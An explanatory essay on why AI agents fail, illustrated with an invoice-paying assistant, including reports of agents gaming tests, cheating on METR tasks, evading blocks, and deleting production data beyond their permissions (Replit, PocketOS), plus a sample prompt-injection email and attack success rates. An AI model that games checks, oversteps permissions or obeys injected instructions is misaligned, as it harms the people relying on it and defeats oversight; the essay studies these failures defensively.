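Clean runs can be more common when errors cluster. Suppose the assistant still averages a 2% error rate, but all of its errors fall in one run out of five, where it gets 10% of steps wrong. About 80% of 50-step runs will then be clean, compared with 36% if the errors were spread evenly. The remaining runs will average five errors each.

METR's data show some clustering of this kind. Zhao cites an analysis in which an agent's repeated runs of the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The furniture maker therefore gains less from rerunning a failed batch, because whatever caused the first failure will often cause another.

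### Errors that agents repair

Agents repair many of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 traces of agents that operated websites and desktop programs. Language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help. Half of the repairs took at most two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, but the slowest took 78.

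The share of errors repaired varied with the model and the task. In the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66%. In the web tasks, agents built on GPT-5 repaired only 33%. If the invoice assistant repaired 52% of its errors, its chance of completing 50 steps would rise from 36% to about 62%.

Repairing only some of the errors in a run made no visible difference to the outcome. Agents completed 60% of tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none. So one remaining error was usually enough to make a run fail, much as the formula assumes. These are only correlations, and easy tasks may lead to both more repairs and more success.

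The same caution applies to the finding that experience helps agents repair errors. After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked before. But the comparison includes only cases where the agent had already repaired an error, so the later errors of the same type may just have been easy to repair.

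Repairs also depend on being able to undo a step. An agent that types the wrong city into a browser's address bar can delete it and try again, but the invoice assistant cannot take back a payment. The assistant's average repair rate across all steps would therefore overstate its ability to recover from its most serious errors.

Some errors are much more dangerous to a run than others. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which researchers derived from more than 1,600 traces, lists 14 types of failure under three headings: system design, communication between agents, and checking of results. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 310 runs in which an agent looked for the cause of outages in computer systems. Repeated steps were common even in successful runs, since an operator often has good reason to check a reading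 twice. Stopping too early, failing to recognise when to stop, and losing the earlier conversation were much more typical of failed runs.

The role of incorrect verification, which includes an agent declaring success without adequate proof, is less clear. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure, but their summary lists it among the errors that a run can survive. They recommend that software require outside evidence, such as a cleared alarm, before letting the agent finish.

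Failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash, the most successful of the three models, averaged 2.6 types of failure, compared with 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Sebin and colleagues conclude that small early errors in the weaker model set off a cascade. The counts alone don't prove this, because a weaker model may also make more unrelated mistakes. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues used a different scheme to sort about 10,000 runs into failures of planning and action, of monitoring progress, and of judging the outcome. They found that certain patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families.

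### Whether more agents help

An integrator might try to catch errors by adding agents, so that one reads the invoices, another checks the suppliers and a third makes the payments. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave teams and single agents the same computing budget, so each member of a team had less to work with. The averages were:

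| Arrangement | Success rate | Error amplification in traces | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents whose answers are joined at the end | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

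The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the amount of text in the traces, of the extra work that poor coordination caused. It does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often. The last column, calculated from the success rates, shows how much more often the teams failed at their tasks. Kim and colleagues themselves put that increase at 1.1 to 1.3 times. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification by itself did not predict how well a team performed.

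The type of task had far more effect on whether a team helped. In financial research, where agents can study a company's filings, news and operations separately, a team under a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. In a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 17% for independent agents. Across all six benchmarks, the average gain from using a team was close to zero.

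Kim and colleagues also report that using a team of agents tends to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is less certain, because the term behind it was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

Paying one invoice is more like the planning task, because the payment depends on the result of the lookup. But a month's invoices are separate jobs, so several agents could divide them up with little coordination.

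Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and expected larger teams to spend too much of their budget on communication. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a design that avoids much of this overhead. Its agents post their findings to a shared store and don't have to wait for each other. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents. A group of seven healthy agents scored 19.4% both with and without an added agent that failed at every step.

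The failing agent did no damage because it posted nothing. An agent that posted a plausible but wrong account number would be a harder test, since the others might accept it without question, as single agents often accept partial data.

### Progress on longer tasks

Small gains in accuracy at each step should greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete, and METR's measurements fit that expectation. Its first analysis, in 2025, found that the 50% horizon of the leading models (the length, in human working time, of tasks they complete half the time) had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026.

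The original tasks are becoming too short to measure the strongest models. Only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or more. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

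The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

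Cheating can distort a model's time horizon even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

The original tasks also left out difficulties that agents face at work. Software could score every task, and the tasks involved no other agents and placed few limits on resources. An agent that writes a program can usually run it and correct the faults before anyone relies on it, but the invoice assistant can't do a trial run with the firm's money.

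### What an average success rate hides

A model that can complete long tasks half the time may be reliable only on much shorter ones. Metavert puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes for 80%. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be almost four hours.

Nobody knows how long a task models can complete with a 99% success rate, a level that much useful work requires. Two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20, as Ord pointed out when he withdrew his hypothesis. The data include too few failures on short tasks to show which curve is right.

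A success rate also gives every failure the same weight. Suppose assistant A fails on 2% of invoices, and each time it stops to ask the clerk, which costs the firm €10 of the clerk's time. Assistant B fails on 0.2%, but each time it sends €1,840 to a stranger. Over 1,000 invoices, A's failures cost €200 and B's cost €3,680 unless the firm recovers the money. B would still rank higher on a benchmark that reported only success rates.

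Albayaydh and colleagues describe a proposal to report several properties of an agent separately, including how consistent it is from run to run and how severe its errors can be. By those measures, recent gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability.

Severe errors may be too rare for an ordinary test to detect. If the assistant paid 228 test invoices correctly, as many as there are tasks in METR's suite, its true rate of misdirected payments could still be as high as 1.3% (at the 95% confidence level). At that rate, a firm that pays a dozen invoices a month would send a payment to the wrong account about every six months.

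## Feedback loops between a model and its surroundings

In a feedback loop, a model's output changes the world or a stored record, and the model later reads the result and acts on it. The record may be a file that lasts for years or only the context of one run. For example, a payment to the wrong account is normally a single loss, but it can recur if the assistant notes the account it paid and reads that note before the next payment.

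Many such loops are useful, as when a coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and corrects the code. They cause problems when the feedback is wrong, leaves out something important or merely repeats what the model wrote earlier.

In a feedback loop, a single error can be enough to cause a failure because it comes back as input. Errors can also accumulate without a loop, over many unrelated steps. Retraining changes the model itself, whereas the loops described below change only its context, its records and the world around it. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) studies a mixture of the two, in which software trains the model during a run on text that includes its own output, so an agent that gets stuck trains on its own repetitions.

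### Revising towards a measured goal

In 2024 Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues described a loop they called in-context reward hacking, in which a model keeps revising its work to do better on a measure, without retraining, and worsens a side effect that the measure leaves out. In their experiments, GPT-4 made tweets more toxic while trying to make them more engaging, and an agent built on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to finish its task. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts these results and reports its own tests of the loop's two mechanisms, output refinement and policy refinement.

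In output refinement, a model keeps rewriting the same piece of work. Wan and colleagues repeatedly asked a model to make its last tweet more engaging, and used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of each version. If the revisions had no effect on toxicity, it would trend upwards in about half of the runs. Toxicity trended upwards in 76% of runs with GPT-4, 85% with Llama-3.1-405B and 55% with GPT-3.5. These figures don't measure how much toxicity rose, so some of the tweets may have remained quite mild.

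In policy refinement, the model changes its approach after a setback. In one simulated task, an agent had to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title, but one item was protected. When the deletion failed, the agent tried to change the item's status to get around the protection, and the software refused that too. Similarly, if the bank required the clerk's approval for payments over €5,000 and rejected a payment of €6,200, the invoice assistant might send two payments of €3,100 instead.

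Wan and colleagues also varied how many tool errors a run could contain, and GPT-4 judged whether the agent had done anything unsafe:

| Maximum tool errors per run | Unsafe runs, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe runs, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 8% |
| 2 | 32% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 6% |

The rise to 32% fits the idea that errors lead a model to try riskier strategies. But the rate fell again with three errors, perhaps because the agent gave up sooner, and GPT-4 showed no increase. A single peak in one old model is weak evidence that errors cause the behaviour. The behaviour still occurs, however. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

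Later work found that revision can also lower the quality it is meant to improve. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one copy of a model edited college application essays and another judged them, over five rounds. Human readers scored the same essays by the same criteria. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the readers' scores, which fell in the last round. A third copy, which judged each essay without the earlier drafts in its context, gave scores close to the readers'. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the readers' scores also rose in the later rounds.

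Other results suggest that better models still have this problem. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview could learn to game a task's rules just by reflecting on earlier attempts in their context. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 184 programming problems. They swapped the expected answers of two tests in each problem, so that a correct program would fail both, and showed the model one failed test at a time. Both models wrote fewer correct programs after revision than before it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse from round to round, although it kept improving when all the tests were right.

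Crude cheating, such as writing the expected answer into the program, was fairly rare. More often, the models seemed to conclude that they had misread the problem, and they solved a different one. Whether this counts as "reward hacking" is debatable, since a programmer who trusted the tests might do the same.

The simplest way to limit the feedback loop is to allow fewer revisions. In the essay experiment with GPT-3.5, readers saw little improvement after the first revision on anything except grammar and punctuation, so stopping there would have lost little. Limiting revisions helps less when the tests are wrong, because most models in *COBALT* lost the most accuracy at the first revision. Another option is to use a judge that has not seen the earlier drafts, but this requires extra model calls.

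More elaborate remedies have greater drawbacks. Wan and colleagues had the model list safety constraints before it started and then choose among several candidate actions at each step. With three candidates, unsafe runs fell from 19% to 4%, but the number of model calls per task rose from 4.6 to 24.4. Chen and colleagues trained small models on examples with misleading test results. In one model, this reduced hacking errors from 855 to 85, but the model did slightly worse on a separate set of problems, apparently because it had become less likely to accept feedback.

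### Repeating a failing call

A model can also get stuck in a loop that doesn't improve any measure. A tool call fails, the error enters the context, and the model tries again. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm, Mandiant. A financial-services company had given an agent direct access to its billing databases to reconcile anomalies in a ledger. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, its formatting tool failed. The agent kept trying to fix the record and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions, although nobody had attacked the system.

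Each call cost about $3.30, so a limit of 50 calls would have kept the bill below $200. But a limit on calls also stops legitimate work. The furniture maker's month-end batch takes about 50 calls when everything goes well, and a run that needs a few extra lookups would end with some invoices unpaid. It might end between a payment and its confirmation, and the clerk would have to work out what the assistant had already done. A limit of ten calls per invoice would stop a loop sooner and leave the clerk less to sort out.

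The harness could also stop a run when the same call fails three times in a row. This check adds almost no overhead, but it misses a model that rewords its request each time. It can also interrupt an agent that has good reason to wait and retry.

A spending cap works only if reaching it stops the run. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing-software company Maxio, found that an agent had used $1,000 of model time over a weekend. The agent's prepaid account charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, points out that such an account does not limit spending. Jenkins considers the agent's efficiency worth an occasional unexpected charge of this size, which may be reasonable for a firm that can afford it.

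The cap also has to work even when the model doesn't follow instructions. The software company Improvado told its agents not to run up a bill, but they did anyway. The agents could use an access key that 161 scripts shared, none of which had a spending cap. Removing the key from the agents' local environment cut daily spending by 99.4%.

The furniture maker's `pay` tool needs its own daily limit even if model usage is capped, because the assistant can send €1,840 to a stranger with a few cents' worth of model calls. This limit will sometimes delay payment of a large but genuine invoice.

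### Long derailments

Some loops begin with a small misunderstanding and last for hundreds of steps. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine, $500 and a daily fee of $2. The agents had to order products by email, stock the machine and set prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run, which ended at $476, the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also wrongly treated ten days without sales as the point at which the business would fail, and announced by email that the business was closing.

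After the model declared the business closed, it interpreted all later evidence as if that were true. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, a sign that the business was still open, but the model treated the fee as theft and reported it to the FBI. When the harness reminded it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could deal with the matter.

A run with o3-mini began with the same mistake about a delivery. Later the model started writing the names of tools in ordinary sentences instead of making valid calls. Each time, the harness sent the same reminder to use its tools, and about 1,300 messages went by before the limit ended the run. If the harness had counted replies without a valid call, it could have ended the run after a dozen.

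Agents sometimes recovered when they found new information. Gemini 2.0 Flash had abandoned its business, but then it found that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

A full context does not explain the breakdowns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling, on average, 51 days after its context filled up, and across nine models the day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day the context filled. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse than those that saw less.

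All these models are old. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version of the test that covers a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. Its headline score is an average of five runs, so four good results can hide one derailment. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents ran 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse, and four of the five did worse than a program that managed stock by fixed rules. Agents therefore still struggle to run businesses over long periods, but a low score could come from ordinary bad decisions as well as from derailments.

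### False entries in long-term memory

The vending agent's false belief ended with its run. But many agents have long-term memory, in which the harness stores notes and shows them to the model in later runs, and a false belief can persist in these notes.

Suppose the integrator gives the invoice assistant a `save_note` tool so it doesn't have to search the register repeatedly. In March the register is offline when Marlow Timber sends an invoice for €1,840. The assistant finds account 0061-2280 in an old email thread and pays the money into it, but the account belongs to the haulier that delivers Marlow's timber. The bank replies "accepted", and the assistant saves a note: "Marlow Timber, account 0061-2280, verified."

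In a new run in April, the assistant reads the note, skips the lookup and pays €2,100 into the same account. The bank accepts this payment too, and the assistant updates the note to "verified, two successful payments". In May Marlow complains that it has received nothing. The assistant consults the note and replies that it has paid both invoices into Marlow's verified account.

The second payment adds almost no evidence that the account is Marlow's. An observation supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The bank would accept a transfer to any open account, so a payment is about equally likely to succeed whether or not the account is Marlow's, and twenty successful payments would be little better evidence than one.

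The Vending-Bench run is a recorded case of the same mechanism, although there the false claim stayed in the context. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) follows toxic language from one message into transcripts and compressed memory, where it can influence later messages. It studies tone, so it does not show how often false facts persist in this way. Attackers can also plant false memories, but the assistant created this one without an attacker.

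Caps on steps or spending would not stop this loop, because each run is short and cheap. A better limit is for the harness to record the source of every stored fact. The harness has to do this itself, because a model that can write "verified" can also write "from the register". The entry would then read "from an email thread, 3 March", and the harness could refuse any payment to an account that did not come from the register. The model could still use its own notes to find information, but they would never count as proof.

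This undoes most of the time savings the notes were meant to provide, because the assistant has to look up the supplier before every payment. Invoices have to wait when the register is offline. A recorded source can also be wrong, for example if Marlow changes banks and nobody updates the register.

Only a check from outside the system would catch that. The clerk could call Marlow on a number from an old contract whenever an account is new or has changed, and could compare Marlow's monthly statement with the firm's payments. These checks are manageable for a dozen suppliers but expensive for thousands.

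### Automated systems that react to each other

The complaint from Marlow might itself come from software. In Vending-Bench, another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the suppliers' replies. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before an order arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. It called the supplier's response evasive and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. The products had arrived, and checking the inventory again would have settled the dispute.

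Systems that react to each other do not always make harmful side effects worse. In another version of the tweet experiment, Wan and colleagues had four copies of a model compete. After each round, all four received the most engaging tweet as the starting point for the next. Toxicity rose in 69% of runs with GPT-4, slightly less often than when the model worked alone, and there was no significant trend with GPT-3.5. Wan and colleagues nevertheless interpret the results as strong reinforcement of harmful side effects.

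Agents can also pick up bad strategies from each other. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies this in agents that write code. In its experiments, models submitted code that gamed the task, but in their written reasoning they left this out or presented it as legitimate. A check of the reasoning alone could therefore miss the strategy as it spread.

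Two systems can get into a loop even if each works as its owner intended. Suppose Marlow's billing agent answers every question about an invoice by sending a corrected copy with a new number. The furniture maker's assistant asks about a difference of €40 on invoice 4510 and receives invoice 4511. It treats this as a second bill and asks about it, so Marlow's agent sends invoice 4512. If the assistant pays new invoices automatically, the furniture maker pays for the same timber several times. An idempotency key for each invoice would not prevent the repeated payments, because every copy has a different number.

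Each firm can limit only its own half of the exchange. The furniture maker could let the assistant send each supplier at most three messages a day before the clerk takes over, although genuine disputes would then take longer to resolve. It could also have the harness match every invoice to a purchase order and pay each order only once, but the firm would then have to write an order for everything it buys, including the small items it now orders by phone.

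## Hidden instructions and excessive permissions

Anyone who knows the furniture maker's email address can put text into its assistant's context, and the assistant can move the firm's money. Suppose a fraudster sends what looks like an ordinary invoice from Marlow Timber for €1,840, with a note that Marlow has changed banks and a new account number. In small print at the end, which the clerk would probably skip, the fraudster adds instructions telling any software that processes the invoice to pay the new account without checking the supplier register.

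The email combines two attacks. The change of bank details is a false statement, an old fraud that also works on human clerks. The small print is a prompt injection, because it works only if the model follows text in an email as if the clerk had written it. A model that never followed instructions in emails could still accept the false account number, so the firm needs protection against both attacks.

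### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone gets to use its legitimate authority for them when they lack that authority themselves. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, which turned customers' source code into working programs, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging information. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

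The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. Checking file names would not have helped for long, because the list of sensitive files kept growing. Hardy proposes replacing names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing file could not get the compiler to change it.

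The invoice assistant also gets its authority from one party and the payment details from another. If it copies the account number from the email into a call to `pay`, it uses the firm's authority to do what the fraudster wants. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies Hardy's analysis to AI agents, predicts that they will greatly increase the number of confused deputies, and recommends capabilities, as Hardy did.

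### Instructions and data in one stream

Tymshare's compiler received the file name in a separate slot, so it could not treat the name as a command. A language model lacks this protection because the clerk's request, the standing instructions and the email all arrive in one context. The harness labels each part with its origin, and developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions over text that arrives through a tool. But this priority is a learned tendency, and no software enforces it the way a schema enforces an argument's type.

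Databases once had a similar weakness, which let attackers run commands by typing them into a form field meant for a name. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Nobody has found a way to separate instructions from data as strictly inside a language model.

Telling the model to ignore the email would not work either, because the assistant needs the amount and the invoice number from it. Genuine suppliers also make requests that the clerk would want the assistant to follow, such as quoting a new reference on the transfer. Whether the assistant should act on a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the clerk wants, and it may not be able to determine either from the sentence alone.

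Attackers already exploit this. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on the coding assistant Cline that began with a prompt injection and installed another agent, OpenClaw, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. OpenClaw had full access to each system. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could let attackers extract a company's data without any action by the user.

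### How often the attacks succeed

OpenAI distinguishes between direct injection, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and indirect injection, in which the malicious text arrives through a tool. The fraudster's email is an indirect injection. Cross writes that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. About 2.9% of the indirect attacks therefore worked. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* puts that rate at 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure a company's chance of a breach.

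Anthropic's figures show faster progress. No attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The same article gives results from a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. Earlier figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and, for Opus 4.6, from VentureBeat:

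| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
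| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts 38% of the time and within a hundred 99% of the time. The actual figure for a hundred was 63%, so some attacks probably failed however often they were repeated. At GPT-6 Sol's rate, a fraudster would need 24 independent attempts for an even chance of success. Real attempts resemble each other, so the number is probably higher, but emails cost almost nothing to send.

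The setting matters as much. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, most attackers with 200 attempts succeeded. A low attack success rate for one product is therefore weak evidence that another is safe, and developers do not test the same products. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four settings, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

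A test with a fixed set of attacks does not account for an attacker's ability to adapt. When Anthropic commissioned a test of the automatic approval setting in its coding agent, Claude Code, the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that setting, and *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that it worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries. Further runs of the same 72 scenarios would not have revealed this, because an attacker looks for cases the testers left out.

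Independent tests still find weaknesses in the newest models. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security vendor and has an interest in such findings, but the results are consistent with OpenAI's view, stated in December 2025, that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. An integrator can reasonably expect most injected emails to fail, but should design the assistant on the assumption that one will eventually work.

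### Separating planning from reading

One way to do so is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In 2025 researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described a system of this kind called CaMeL, whose name refers to Hardy's capabilities. It uses two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and it writes a short program. A reading model extracts information from emails and web pages but cannot call any tools. For the request "Pay the invoice from Marlow Timber", the program might do the following:

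1. Fetch the latest email from Marlow Timber.
2. Ask the reading model for the amount and the invoice number.
3. Look up Marlow Timber's account in the supplier register.
4. Pay that amount into the account from the register.
5. Send a confirmation.

The fraudster's small print cannot add a step or redirect the payment, because the planning model never receives that text and the account number comes from the register. CaMeL also records the source of every value while the program runs and checks each tool call against the firm's rules.

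The reading model can still return a false value. The fraudster might get it to report an amount of €18,400, which the program would pay into Marlow's real account. A rule could require every amount from an email to match a purchase order, but someone has to think of that rule and write it.

CaMeL's protection makes agents somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as email and banking, agents completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. The loss is greatest for requests that nobody can plan without reading the material first, such as "Deal with today's emails from suppliers." The assistant would have to ask the clerk what to do about each email, and people who are asked for many approvals tend to give them without much thought.

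The pipeline from the first section offers much of the same protection with less overhead, because its programmer set the steps before any email arrived. Unlike the pipeline, CaMeL can make a new plan for each request, but a firm that only wants to pay invoices may not need this.

### Withholding one of three powers

A simpler approach is to leave out one of the ingredients that an attack needs. In 2025 Simon Willison warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, because an attacker can then have the agent steal the data. Meta later proposed a broader rule, under which an agent without human supervision should have at most two of three powers:

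- reading untrusted input
- reaching private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

A fraudster who wants a payment from the furniture maker doesn't need the firm's private data, only an email that the assistant reads and a tool that can make payments. Meta's broader wording covers this case because the bank account counts as a sensitive system, so the assistant has all three powers.

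Taking away any of them makes the assistant less useful. If it cannot read emails from outsiders, the clerk has to type in every invoice. If it cannot reach the register or the bank account, it cannot pay anyone. If it cannot act on its own, it can still read the invoices, look up the suppliers and prepare the payments, but the clerk has to release them, so nothing gets paid outside working hours. For a dozen invoices a month, this last arrangement causes the firm little inconvenience.

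The firm can also restrict a power without removing it. A harness that refuses payments to accounts outside the register would have prevented the repeated payments to the haulier. It would also block payments to the fraudster's account unless the fraudster got that account into the register. The firm should therefore not give the assistant a tool that edits the register, and the clerk should call Marlow on a known number before changing an entry.

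### What an agent is told and what it can do

The furniture maker could put the same restriction in the assistant's instructions, but the model could ignore it, just as it could ignore the instruction to look up the supplier first. The difference between an agent's instructions and its permissions also matters when there is no attacker.

In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system. The agent changed it anyway, deleting data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data.

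### The PocketOS deletion

A better-documented case followed on 24 April 2026. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles, kept its database with the cloud host Railway. The founder of PocketOS recounts the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage.

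The agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The deletion also seemed to erase Railway's own backups of the volume, and the latest copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

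On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. It eventually recovered the data from separate disaster backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway had confirmed the recovery.

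The two companies give different accounts of the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and he writes that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes. He maintains that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's response by Abdelwahab, describes the token as having access to the whole account, the broadest level available, and lists narrower tokens for a single workspace or project, down to one environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

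Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list work in fewer places, but he does not say they limit what can be done there. A token for the staging environment alone would have protected the live database. But Crane wanted to manage the domains of the company's services, presumably including the live ones, and a token for the live environment might still have allowed the deletion of that environment's volume. Only a token restricted to domains would clearly have prevented this. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the one for third-party apps acting on a user's behalf might offer permissions that specific.

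The agent also had written rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it quoted rules against guessing and against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane confirms that the quoted rules match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's. The git rule did not literally cover a request to a cloud host. It could have been worded more broadly, but Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the token system and the host must enforce the limits.

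This case resembles Hardy's story. Crane gave the token authority for one purpose, the agent used it for another, and Railway's system checked only whether the token was valid. It was not a prompt injection, though, because no outsider planted an instruction.

### A disputed deletion in Sweden

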